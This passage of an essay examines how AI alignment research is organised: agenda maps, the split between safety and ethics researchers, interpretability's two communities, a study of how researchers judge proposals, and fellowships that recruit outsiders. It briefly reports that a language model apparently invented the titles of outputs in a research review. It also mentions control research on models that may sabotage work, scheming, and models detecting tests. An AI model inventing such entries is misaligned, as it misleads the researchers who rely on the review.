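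McAleese also gave each organisation a category. Organisations labelled interpretability have about 120 people, while active organisations in agent foundations have 8. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. Another 10 people work at organisations labelled "interdisciplinary". The labels describe an organisation's subject, so a physicist at an interpretability company is counted under interpretability, and the table doesn't show that they came from physics.

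### Mapping the agendas

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, looked for the field's divisions in its texts. They took posts from the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss alignment, and papers from the preprint server arXiv. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects got similar numbers, and a standard program sorted the results into five clusters:

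- agent alignment, about AI systems that act in an environment and usually learn by trial and error;
- alignment foundations, about basic concepts and formal theory;
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output;
- AI governance;
- value alignment, about working out what people want and getting AI systems to respect it.

Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a researcher who read only one would have missed much of the field. But some researchers worked across clusters. Stuart Armstrong was among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, and Paul Christiano in two. The program's user also chooses the number of clusters, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledged that choosing five was partly subjective. They added that two texts on similar subjects may use different methods and serve different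 agendas. Their map is therefore a better guide to the field's topics than to its schools.

The *Shallow review* is more recent and finer-grained. It covers the year to the end of November 2025. Software filtered the papers and posts, and people then sorted them by hand. Its entries add up to 74 agendas and 772 outputs, with some outputs listed more than once.

| Part of the list | Agendas | Outputs | An example |
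|---|---|---|---|
| Studying and controlling models from the outside | 25 | 222 | Getting useful work from a model while assuming it may try to sabotage it |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Breaking a model's internal activity into separate concepts |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Attacking current models to see what they do |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Wentworth's natural abstractions |
| Many agents, and whose values to follow | 6 | 62 | Game theory for groups of AI systems |
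| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | Debate |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | AI systems that predict but do not act |

These numbers are approximate. A researcher whose agenda was on the list reported that the three outputs attributed to it had made-up titles, apparently generated by a language model.

The 74 agendas are not necessarily 74 schools. The reviewers count something as an agenda if its papers share methods or aims, or if its researchers share leaders or collaborators. Some agendas are tightly organised, such as Anthropic's work on circuits inside neural networks. Others, such as iterative alignment, have no leader, and their researchers hardly think of them as agendas. The reviewers also guessed which basic problems each agenda would help to solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the problem of specifying human values and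 6 to the problem of building a system that accepts correction. Many agendas may therefore be different attempts at the same problem, which is the kind of diversity that Kitcher's chemists needed.

The list grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* attributes this both to a growing field and to a more thorough search, so the increase in links doesn't mean that research grew fourfold. The reviewers also changed how they divided the field, making agendas in the 2025 edition "less charisma-based and more about solution type". Soares had named individual leaders, each pursuing a separate vision. If researchers increasingly identify an agenda by its method, newcomers can join without adopting a leader's whole view of the problem. But the reviewers chose the categories, so the change may partly reflect their own preferences.

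The reviewers say in the *Methodology* that they searched for criticisms of each agenda and found technical ones "somewhat rare", although they thought their search had missed many. Researchers who seldom criticise rival agendas in detail probably don't test them much either. This is weak evidence of fragmentation, but it concerns how researchers respond to work from other agendas, which a count of agendas doesn't measure.

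Researchers can agree on a list of problems more easily than on the answers. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out shared priorities under headings such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems, which are broad enough to include almost everyone's work. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats a "lack of stable scientific consensus" as one of the main reasons problems remain open.

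### Safety and ethics

AI safety and AI ethics have long been separate communities. Safety researchers tend to study loss of control and catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers study bias, accountability and harms that are already happening. Some people in ethics say that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping present victims. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. Both communities use the word "alignment" but disagree about what it should mean.

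Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, checked the matches with a language model, and kept 6,442. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They classified each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

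Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one community. They report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The overall percentage is higher than both because a collaboration between the communities counts in both groups' percentages but only once in the overall one. For each such collaboration, the two smaller percentages imply 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1 per cent, were within one community.

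The figures fit together in this way only if the calculation has just two groups, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left these people out or assigned each of them to one side, so the headline figure doesn't show the people most likely to connect the communities as a separate group. Some of them may count as mixed only because of how the keywords were matched. "Transparency" is on the ethics list and "AI transparency" is on the safety list, so one topic can match both, and people who write more papers have more chances to match a keyword by accident.

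The two groups are still separated. 83 per cent of their links are within a group, whereas about 51 per cent would be if groups of these sizes collaborated at random. That difference gives a modularity of about 0.33, compared with 0.49 if the groups never worked together.

The best-connected authors link nearly everyone, and their position has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller say that contact between the two communities depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the communities. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent.

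They also counted how many pairs of authors were within five co-authorship steps of each other. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 per cent were, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics authors were that close. Ethics researchers were therefore less often connected to one another than to safety researchers, which does not look like a split between two close-knit groups.

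The network leaves out authors with only one paper in the collection, who make up 78 per cent of the total and must include most newcomers. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much alignment theory appears. Two groups that write few papers together may still use each other's results, or may study different things, as Kuhn's postscript allows. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test of whether a model can resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating groups of people fairly. Such a test would show whether the communities can use each other's work without first settling what alignment means.

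### Two communities inside interpretability

Interpretability is the clearest example in alignment research of outsiders entering in large numbers. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of interpretability from the viewpoint of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

NLP researchers were analysing the insides of language models by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the field's conferences. One of their standard tools was the *probe*, a simple program trained to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's internal activity. They learned that in a badly designed experiment, a probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model, so they developed baselines and stricter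 tests.

The other community grew out of research on images. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for the study of circuits, which are small groups of connected parts that carry out a task. He wanted to distinguish it from the usual method of highlighting the pixels that most affected a model's answer. Studying circuits was new in image research. Several of the researchers later moved to Anthropic and in 2021 began studying language models, where a community with similar goals and methods already existed.

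They did make discoveries there, including the *induction head*, a component that helps a model continue a pattern. Given the sequence A B A B A, it locates the B that followed an earlier A and helps the model predict B next. NLP researchers had already described individual components of this general kind, but the newer work explained how pairs of them interact, and it excited NLP researchers.

Many more people followed, a lot of them drawn by arguments that AI might threaten human survival. Some came from outside machine learning. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some in the alignment community argued against formal publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed, and the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of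 interest.

When the newer group began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that it was rediscovering old methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one prominent paper did not engage with about five years of research, including better baselines. Another researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". An influential guide for newcomers also credited a 2022 paper with *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. Researchers had applied the method to neural networks by 2020.

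These two communities were separate but did not disagree much. They wanted to know the same things about the same models and often used the same techniques, whereas Kuhn's early schools disagreed about what light or electricity was. The communities' separation was more like that of the physicists who rediscovered Price's model of citations. It led to repeated work and mistakes, since the newer group's probes were open to criticisms that NLP researchers had already made of their own probes.

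Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and they rely on examples and public complaints rather than a count of who cited whom. They also classify a paper by its lead authors' background and contacts, so an outsider's paper belongs to the newer community regardless of its method. This means they can't test whether newcomers with other backgrounds would have joined the older community.

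### Shared tests and DeepMind's retreat

The older community adopted the newcomers' name fairly quickly, as students, money and attention were flowing to "mechanistic" work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that by 2024 people were using the word for almost any research on the insides of language models. They found better signs of unity in meetings that had speakers from both communities, and in a benchmark that researchers linked to the newer community had built to test that community's causal methods on linguistic tasks. But the newer group still mostly avoided the specialised NLP conferences.

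In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues, including Belinkov and Wiegreffe, released *MIB*, a benchmark that scores methods on how well they locate the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour. BlackboxNLP ran a competition based on it. The benchmark served a purpose similar to that of the phage group's seven viruses, because researchers from the two communities could now test their methods on the same models and tasks and compare the scores. The communities remain separate, but if someone publishes an old method as a new one, others are now more likely to notice that it does no better.

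The *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to break a model's activity into separate concepts, was one method that did poorly in such comparisons. It had become the newer community's favourite tool after promising results at Anthropic in 2023. In one part of *MIB*, the autoencoder's concepts were no better than the model's raw neurons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already reported in March 2025 that simple probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

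Late in 2025, DeepMind pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The team, led by Neel Nanda, stopped trying to reverse-engineer a model completely and turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes this as using lightweight tools, such as probes, on concrete safety problems and checking progress on test tasks.

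DeepMind's change of direction brought one of the largest teams in the newer community closer to the older one's standards. The team now judged a method by whether it beat simpler methods at something useful, whichever community had invented it. But the change also opened a disagreement about aims among mechanistic researchers, since others still want a full account of how models work. The *Shallow review* lists only 3 outputs under pragmatic interpretability, against 33 for reverse engineering and 44 for sparse autoencoders and related methods. Its coverage ended just as DeepMind changed direction, so these figures describe the field before the change.

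Saphra and Wiegreffe had already warned in 2024 that the alignment community might lose interest in mechanistic work, and that many researchers and some funding might then leave. But they thought others would probably carry on, because both communities are curious about how models work and believe people should understand the tools they use. If they are right, some of the people who enter a field in a wave can stay even after the original reason for entering has gone.

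### Too close together?

Other critics think the field's main weakness is that its members are too alike. Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a community that shares funders, offices, friends and partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Since January 2024, one funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

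The article argues that in such a community "groupthink may be mistaken for truth" and that research gathers in a few small clusters. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety blamed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Other critics said research on whether AI systems secretly scheme against people resembled the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which researchers read too much into the apes' behavior. They also pointed out that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers on scheming.

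People inside the community gave practical reasons for staying within it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that conferences are too slow for research on the newest models, because even the fastest take about three months to publish a paper. Alex Altair of Dovetail said that hiring someone he already knows saves him the work of vetting a stranger. When David Krueger, an academic, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at conferences, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

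A field can be both closed to outsiders and divided internally. Interpretability's newcomers, for example, belonged to a close community but were cut off from NLP. How concentrated alignment research is depends on the measure. The five largest agendas in the *Shallow review* account for only a quarter of its outputs, which doesn't suggest a few small clusters. But the review set out to cover every agenda, including tiny ones, and outputs are a poor guide to effort. Iterative alignment has 18 listed outputs and an estimated 500 or more people, while agent foundations has 10 outputs and, by McAleese's figures, about 8 people.

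Headcount partly supports the charge of insularity. Most people in the field work on improving current models, and most of the many agendas are pursued by small groups. Soares's description of leaders who each go their own way may still be accurate for theorists, but they are now a small part of the field. Shared funding could also help maintain variety, because a funder that pays for many groups can see which approaches are short of people. Wu and O'Connor recommended that funders maintain variety this way. How well they do it depends partly on whether anyone can recognise a good neglected proposal.

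### Can researchers recognise a good proposal?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much alignment researchers agree when they judge research proposals. They used an AI model to write 135 proposals for experimental safety research, in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people assigned to each question. After scoring alone, the four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the people in the other pair.

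| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Experienced researchers who scored proposals alone agreed hardly more often than two people choosing at random, who would agree half the time. Talking to one colleague did not bring them closer to agreement with the other pair. Agreement rose clearly only when people had talked and also felt strongly confident, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons.

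Researchers can have some ability to pick the better proposal even when they seldom agree. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability *p*. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². They agree 53 per cent of the time if *p* is 62 per cent, and 68 per cent of the time if *p* is 80 per cent. A judge who is right 62 per cent of the time is of some use, but a funder would need to combine many such judgements to choose reliably. The sample is also too small to rule out a *p* of 50 per cent.

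To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that humans agree on 77 per cent of these. This is not a general rate of agreement, because they selected cases on which people were likely to agree. AI models cannot yet resolve the disagreement, since the best one in the original test, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60 per cent of the time.

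Recordings of the discussions showed why people had disagreed. An AI model sorted the reasons, so the shares are rough:

- 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases;
- 21 per cent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success;
- 17 per cent came from one person misreading the proposal;
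- 9 per cent came from one person not knowing about earlier work;
- 11 per cent came from confusing text or uncertainty about how closely a proposal should answer the question;
- 19 per cent had other causes.

More than a third of the disagreements could therefore have been avoided with clearer proposals, more careful reading or better knowledge of the literature. The first two reasons are harder to remove. They resemble the differences between schools, such as the dispute over whether success on weaker systems carries over to AGI.

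All ten researchers came from MATS or from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and all did experimental work. The study therefore shows that people from one part of the field can disagree about quality nearly as often as they agree. It does not compare them with theorists, who could disagree more. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because the same AI model wrote all of them and the first comparisons were between answers to the same question. Researchers agreed more often when they scored one proposal much higher than another.

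Judging untested ideas is difficult in older fields too. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' publication decisions in management research. The trained models could judge the quality of research pitches in ways that neither standard AI models nor human experts could. Management has had journals and professors for generations, so alignment's youth can't be the only reason alignment researchers disagree about proposals. But management researchers have a long record of journal decisions to learn from, even if those decisions are an imperfect measure of quality.

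If researchers cannot tell which proposals are good, a weak agenda can keep its supporters and a strong one may not attract any. Rival schools can then last a long time even if everyone is reasonable. Results are easier to judge than proposals, as interpretability's benchmarks show, but only when people agree on what to measure.

### How much of this did outsiders cause?

The disagreements in *TASTE* arose among people with similar experience in the same institutions, so a field made up only of insiders would probably have many of the same disagreements. The divide between safety and ethics does reflect different intellectual origins. Roytburg and Miller trace safety to philosophical arguments about the survival of humanity, and ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. But they did not record what the researchers in their sample had studied, and two computer scientists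 could easily end up on opposite sides.

Interpretability is the closest example of outsiders dividing a field, because people from elsewhere built a second community beside an existing one. But the newcomers differed from NLP researchers in more than training. They also had their own funders, their own places to publish and a different reason for doing the work, and any of these could have kept the two groups apart. The division began in 2021, when Olah's colleagues moved from images to language. They were already experienced machine-learning researchers and were outsiders only to NLP.

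## Programmes that recruited for variety

Several programmes have tried to bring unusual thinkers, or scientists from other disciplines, into alignment. Their organisers know who applied, whom they accepted and what those people worked on next, so we can learn more about newcomers from their reports than from a map of the field. But the organisers also did most of the evaluation themselves, often within weeks or months of a programme's end, which is early to judge a new line of research.

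### Refine's five participants

Adam Shimi ran the Refine programme from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He wanted to produce more *conceptual* researchers, each with a radically different agenda. Conceptual researchers work out what the alignment problem is and how to solve it.

Shimi gave his reasons in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought none of the existing approaches would lead to a full solution, but he expected many to be "productive mistakes" that others could build on. He also argued that important discoveries in difficult subjects have often come from many partial views rather than from one genius who sees through the irrelevant details. He cited Chang's chapters on electrolysis and atomic chemistry as examples, so Refine was partly an attempt to give alignment the variety that Chang admired in nineteenth-century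 chemistry.

Shimi blamed mentoring for some of the lack of variety. Newcomers usually learned the field from an established researcher and absorbed that person's assumptions about what the problem was, which made it hard to explore a very different approach later. Other people stayed away because they thought they had to read all the earlier literature or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning. He thought much good conceptual work used only the basics. Those who started alone got almost no feedback.

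Refine therefore had a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who was supposed to see the merits and faults of almost any approach without promoting one of his own. The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers support their claims. In the other ten weeks, participants proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and failings of each one with Shimi, and then either developed it or wrote it up and moved on. The reading beforehand included posts by Wentworth, Christiano and Soares, so participants started with some exposure to existing ideas.

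Shimi selected first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and last for understanding of the problem. Of the five people he chose, four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it, so most were not outsiders to the subject.

The programme aimed to produce more researchers like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy. A few weeks after it ended, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Soares later used Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy as examples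 of researchers who do not speed each other up, so a perfect score would have meant five more separate research directions.

The participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all said they would highly recommend the programme. Five established researchers, including Wentworth and Kosoy, had agreed in advance to assess at least some of the work. Shimi, who assigned the score himself, reports that several alignment researchers thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, and that there was also negative feedback.

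He gave several reasons for the failure. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, the communities alignment already recruited from. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and there was "no way" he would find a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the strain of working independently, had their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these. He would also have spent more of the early weeks on finding holes in people's models of alignment and surveying existing research.

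Only the complaint about advertising concerns variety. The others concern how ready participants were to do independent research, and a more varied group could have had the same trouble. Five people are also too few to show that the method cannot work. If each participant had a 20 per cent chance of starting a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. The result is strong evidence only against a success rate of roughly 45 per cent or more, and a rate that high would be very surprising for a three-month course.

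Shimi later doubted the goal as well, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation with the hardest questions, such as what researchers would have to do to solve alignment. He thought that might be right if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he led a team at Conjecture that was working on those questions, and he thought other people were better at building the field, so he decided not to run a second round. This argument is about how he should spend his own time, and it does little to weaken his case for variety.

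### AFFINE and the search for frames

Linda Linsefors, one of the five people in Refine, and Kosoy were mentors at the first AFFINE seminar in 2026. Thirty participants spent a month living together and working on alignment theory. The organisers wanted them to look for *frames*, meaning ways of stating the problem that later research could build on.

Drawing on Kuhn, they argue that nobody has stated the core problems of alignment well enough for normal science to begin, yet funders reward visible results and most training programmes expect them within months. A newcomer can reliably meet that deadline only by adopting someone else's framing of the problem. Wentworth's hypothetical Bob responds to the same pressure.

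The organisers add a newer reason based on AI systems getting very good at clearly stated technical problems with checkable answers. Developers can reward success on these problems during training, so the organisers expect AI to keep improving faster at research within a frame than at finding one. People also struggle to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. If AI does most of the research, progress may depend on the few people who can tell whether the research addresses the right question.

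AFFINE's evidence for the first half of this argument includes a report from Abram Demski, one of the mentors, that Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" in helping him make progress. The second half is a forecast. AI models did poorly in the *TASTE* experiment, but the researchers hardly agreed with each other either, so people may not be very good at recognising the right question.

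Most participants had a substantial background in science, technology or mathematics, but their knowledge of alignment varied. The organisers thought ordinary mentoring would not work, because good mentors are scarce and following one does not encourage people to develop their own vision. AFFINE had nineteen mentors, some there only part of the time, but participants learned mostly from one another. They used an app to list the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them.

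The organisers also told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually relieved the pressure for quick results by telling participants outright that they were there for "ambitious, holistic theory work" and should avoid experiments and anything they could mostly finish in a month. This also steered all thirty towards one kind of research.

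Some of the variety was unplanned. Several participants worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication, which the organisers at first considered a flaw in a theory seminar. These participants said they found the seminar much more useful than governance events, and AFFINE now plans to recruit more people like them.

A month later, participants gave AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 when asked how strongly they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 people from the seminar. These are self-reports, and the organisers say the numbers don't matter and that they cannot measure the freer thinking they most wanted. Thirty people could give a high score for changed understanding whether they had each developed their own view or all adopted the same one. In the laboratory experiments, people in constant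 contact often settled on similar answers, and AFFINE's participants spent a month in one house, though they had no leaderboard to copy from.

### Scientists from other disciplines

Refine and AFFINE looked mainly for unusual ways of thinking, while PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) looks for people trained in other disciplines. It pairs researchers who study brains, evolution, economies and other complex systems with alignment mentors for about three months. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

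The first fellowship, in 2022, had 121 applicants. About 60 completed a trial task, about 40 had interviews, and 20 took part. PIBBSS counts roughly five from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Six had almost no previous contact with arguments about AI risk, and another ten had heard of them but not of the technical discussion. By that measure the fellows were much more clearly outsiders than Refine's participants, although the organisers admitted they had done badly at attracting legal and political theorists, sociologists and other theoretical social scientists.

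The organisers judged that between 6 and 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. How well a project went depended partly on its area of alignment.

| Area | Fellows, roughly | Organisers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | Among the most consistent progress |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | Among the most consistent progress |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired AI | 2 | Among the most consistent progress |
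| Basic questions about aligning machine-learning systems | 5 | Results varied more, and mentors were less enthusiastic |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | Useful for raising neglected questions |
| Experiments on machine learning | 2 | Gained from an interdisciplinary perspective |

Even in the first three areas, only about half the projects gained momentum. The organisers attribute the difference to vocabulary. A philosopher or physicist who joins agent foundations can talk to people there almost at once, because their questions are much like those of decision theory or information theory. Someone who wants to use evolutionary biology to explain how a neural network learns must first work out which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of training, and nobody knows this in enough detail. The projects that managed this translation were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine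 learning.

So outsiders found it easiest to contribute where alignment already resembled their own subject. They don't need a long apprenticeship there, but they can also keep many of the assumptions they arrived with, and Kuhn thought schools begin this way. The theoretical areas are small enough that a few fellows a year could noticeably change them while hardly affecting the rest of the field.

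The organisers were disappointed by how little the first fellows had made public by the end of the summer. They suspected academic careers were part of the reason, because fellows preferred to aim for papers, which take longer than forum posts. Some projects also continued after the summer. Other researchers can't use or criticise a result until it is public, but academics' habit of building on earlier work shows in careful papers.

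The fellowship changed over the next two rounds. *Retrospective* (Nora and Dusan, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than those in 2022. A handful had no mentor because the organisers were excited by their plans and trusted them to work alone. The organisers thought this went well. Most projects drew on natural systems. One fellow, who had studied how army ants hunt together, looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models, while a law professor proposed making AI developers strictly liable for catastrophic risks.

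Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer directly to the study of artificial networks, and that some may be useless there. The fellow wanted to combine several methods, including mechanistic interpretability, rather than replace one with another. A newcomer who reports that part of an imported method fails helps the field, and is unlikely to found a rival school on that method.

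By 2024 the fellowship had moved from Prague to a London office it shared with other AI safety researchers. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* lists twelve projects, several of them within existing agendas. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor in Toronto, extended the mathematics behind singular learning theory, which some interpretability researchers use to study how networks develop during training. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, challenged a basic assumption about sparse autoencoders by finding that the concepts they pick out do not appear independently. Some combinations are far more common than others.

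Clarke is a good example of an outsider who took up a research agenda and tested it. Other fellows brought subjects that alignment researchers had studied less. Aron Vallinder used ideas from cultural evolution to study cooperation among language models, and Euan McLean proposed experiments on whether such models could be conscious.

PIBBSS reported that this round had more senior fellows, more work that was ready to publish, more research on present-day AI systems and closer contact with other safety researchers. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10. But the organisers also wanted to improve the balance of research directions next time, and described that balance as the programme's usual strength. The fellowship seems to have become less varied as it improved by the field's ordinary standards. One mentor praised a project as "a 70th percentile paper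 in mech interp", judging the entrant's work against an existing agenda.

The latest round, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, also seeks people from linguistics, media studies and the humanities, so the organisers might find the linguist whom Shimi had no chance of finding. Applicants do not need a project. PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* explains that the organisers match fellows with mentors and help to develop projects during the interviews. It also says that earlier fellows have gone on to Anthropic, Google, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, or have founded safety organisations, but a list of employers cannot show whether they kept their old discipline's approach, took up their employer's, or combined the two.

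Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another of Refine's participants, later helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that impressed Wentworth. A conference can bring people from different disciplines together without giving them supervisors, but it gives them little help after they go home. Wentworth's praise is one visitor's impression and doesn't include a count of who attended or what they did next. In 2026 a research residency that ILIAD had planned with PIBBSS became a fellowship under ILIAD's name.

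### Sixty government-backed projects

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spends much more money on recruiting outsiders. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60 projects with a total of about £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

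The institute names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields represented, but its announcement does not say how many projects came from each. One grant went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape what people do. They plan to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether designers could influence that adaptation by choosing what the system remembers and forgets. Economists have had little reason to study such choices in people, because people cannot forget things on command.

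Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are working on *optimisers*, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers make it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Their alternative is designed to produce outcomes that follow a known probability distribution. They will test whether this holds at a useful scale, and whether developers could use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

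Not every recipient is an outsider. Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, for example, received a grant for an AI system meant to judge hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. ELLIS Institute reports that three of its AI researchers will use their funding to study how models detect that they are being tested, a topic other safety researchers already work on.

Entrants in this programme keep their own tools but mostly work on questions chosen by someone else. UK AISI published a list of research areas, organised by discipline so that an economist or a mathematician could find the relevant part quickly. UK AISI says it concentrated on areas the AI safety community underrates. But it also says that many of the alignment questions concern debate and related ways of supervising AI, because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those. Applicants could propose something else if they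 could show how it was relevant to the problem.

Thomas Kwa recommended applying one's own methods to other people's problems. This is an efficient way to get variety without fragmentation if the questions are good, but if they rest on a shared mistake, sixty projects may repeat it, and funding so many disciplines will bring less benefit.

None of the projects has run long enough for anyone to judge this. UK AISI had expected to take new applications in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Other academic grants should follow.

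### Entering through a mentor

Most newcomers do not come in through programmes like these. MATS places about 120 people in each cohort with established researchers, while the first Refine cohort, the first AFFINE seminar and the first three PIBBSS fellowships had about 85 participants between them. MATS's *Stream overview* describes streams led by experts, each with its own research agenda and methodology. Most of the technical streams are empirical.

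Shimi called this model an accelerated PhD. A reader of his report on Refine pointed out that MATS had recruited almost entirely from communities already interested in AI safety, and seemed to favour applicants with previous work or contacts in the field. Another reader, who took part in the 2021–22 MATS pilot, remembered it as more open-ended and varied than later rounds. PIBBSS also moved closer to the existing field as it grew, so the change may have more to do with what funders and mentors want than with either programme's founders.

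Other programmes work similarly. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, who investigate some of its highest-priority safety questions with its researchers as mentors. Over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship, including *TASTE*. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship with 129 alumni, tells applicants that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than their overall background.

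Starting recruits on a mentor's project is a sensible way to train them. Mentors know which ideas have already failed, and a beginner who joins a working project can contribute within months. But recruits trained this way are unlikely to start many new schools. A physicist who enters through a mentor's interpretability project will probably become an interpretability researcher who knows a lot of physics.

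### Where the differences may disappear

Entrants can lose a distinctive view at several points, or drop out because they hold it. People from some disciplines never hear about a programme, and reviewers may prefer applicants whose plans they recognise. Mentors pass on their assumptions, short deadlines favour established methods, and the next employer has its own agenda.

Modest effects of selection and mentoring can combine to remove most new agendas. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants would start a new agenda if left alone, and that a programme accepts them half as often as the rest. They then make up about 18 per cent of the participants. If half of them take up their mentor's agenda, only about 9 per cent of the graduates will start one of their own. Anyone who looked only at the graduates might conclude that outsiders rarely bring new agendas, even though selection and mentoring had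 removed most of them.

The programmes' reports are compatible with this explanation but don't establish it. Refine removed the specialist mentor, and its participants still produced nothing radically different. Selection may have already made them too alike, as Shimi thought, or very few people may be able to start a new agenda in three months under any kind of mentor. Soares would favour the second explanation, since he thinks people with a usable vision of their own are rare.

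Entrants may also change their minds for good reasons, such as running into the common obstacle that Wentworth described. If a mentor shows a biologist why an analogy with evolution fails, the field loses a view but is better off. In a count of surviving agendas, this would look the same as a biologist dropping a good idea to please a mentor.

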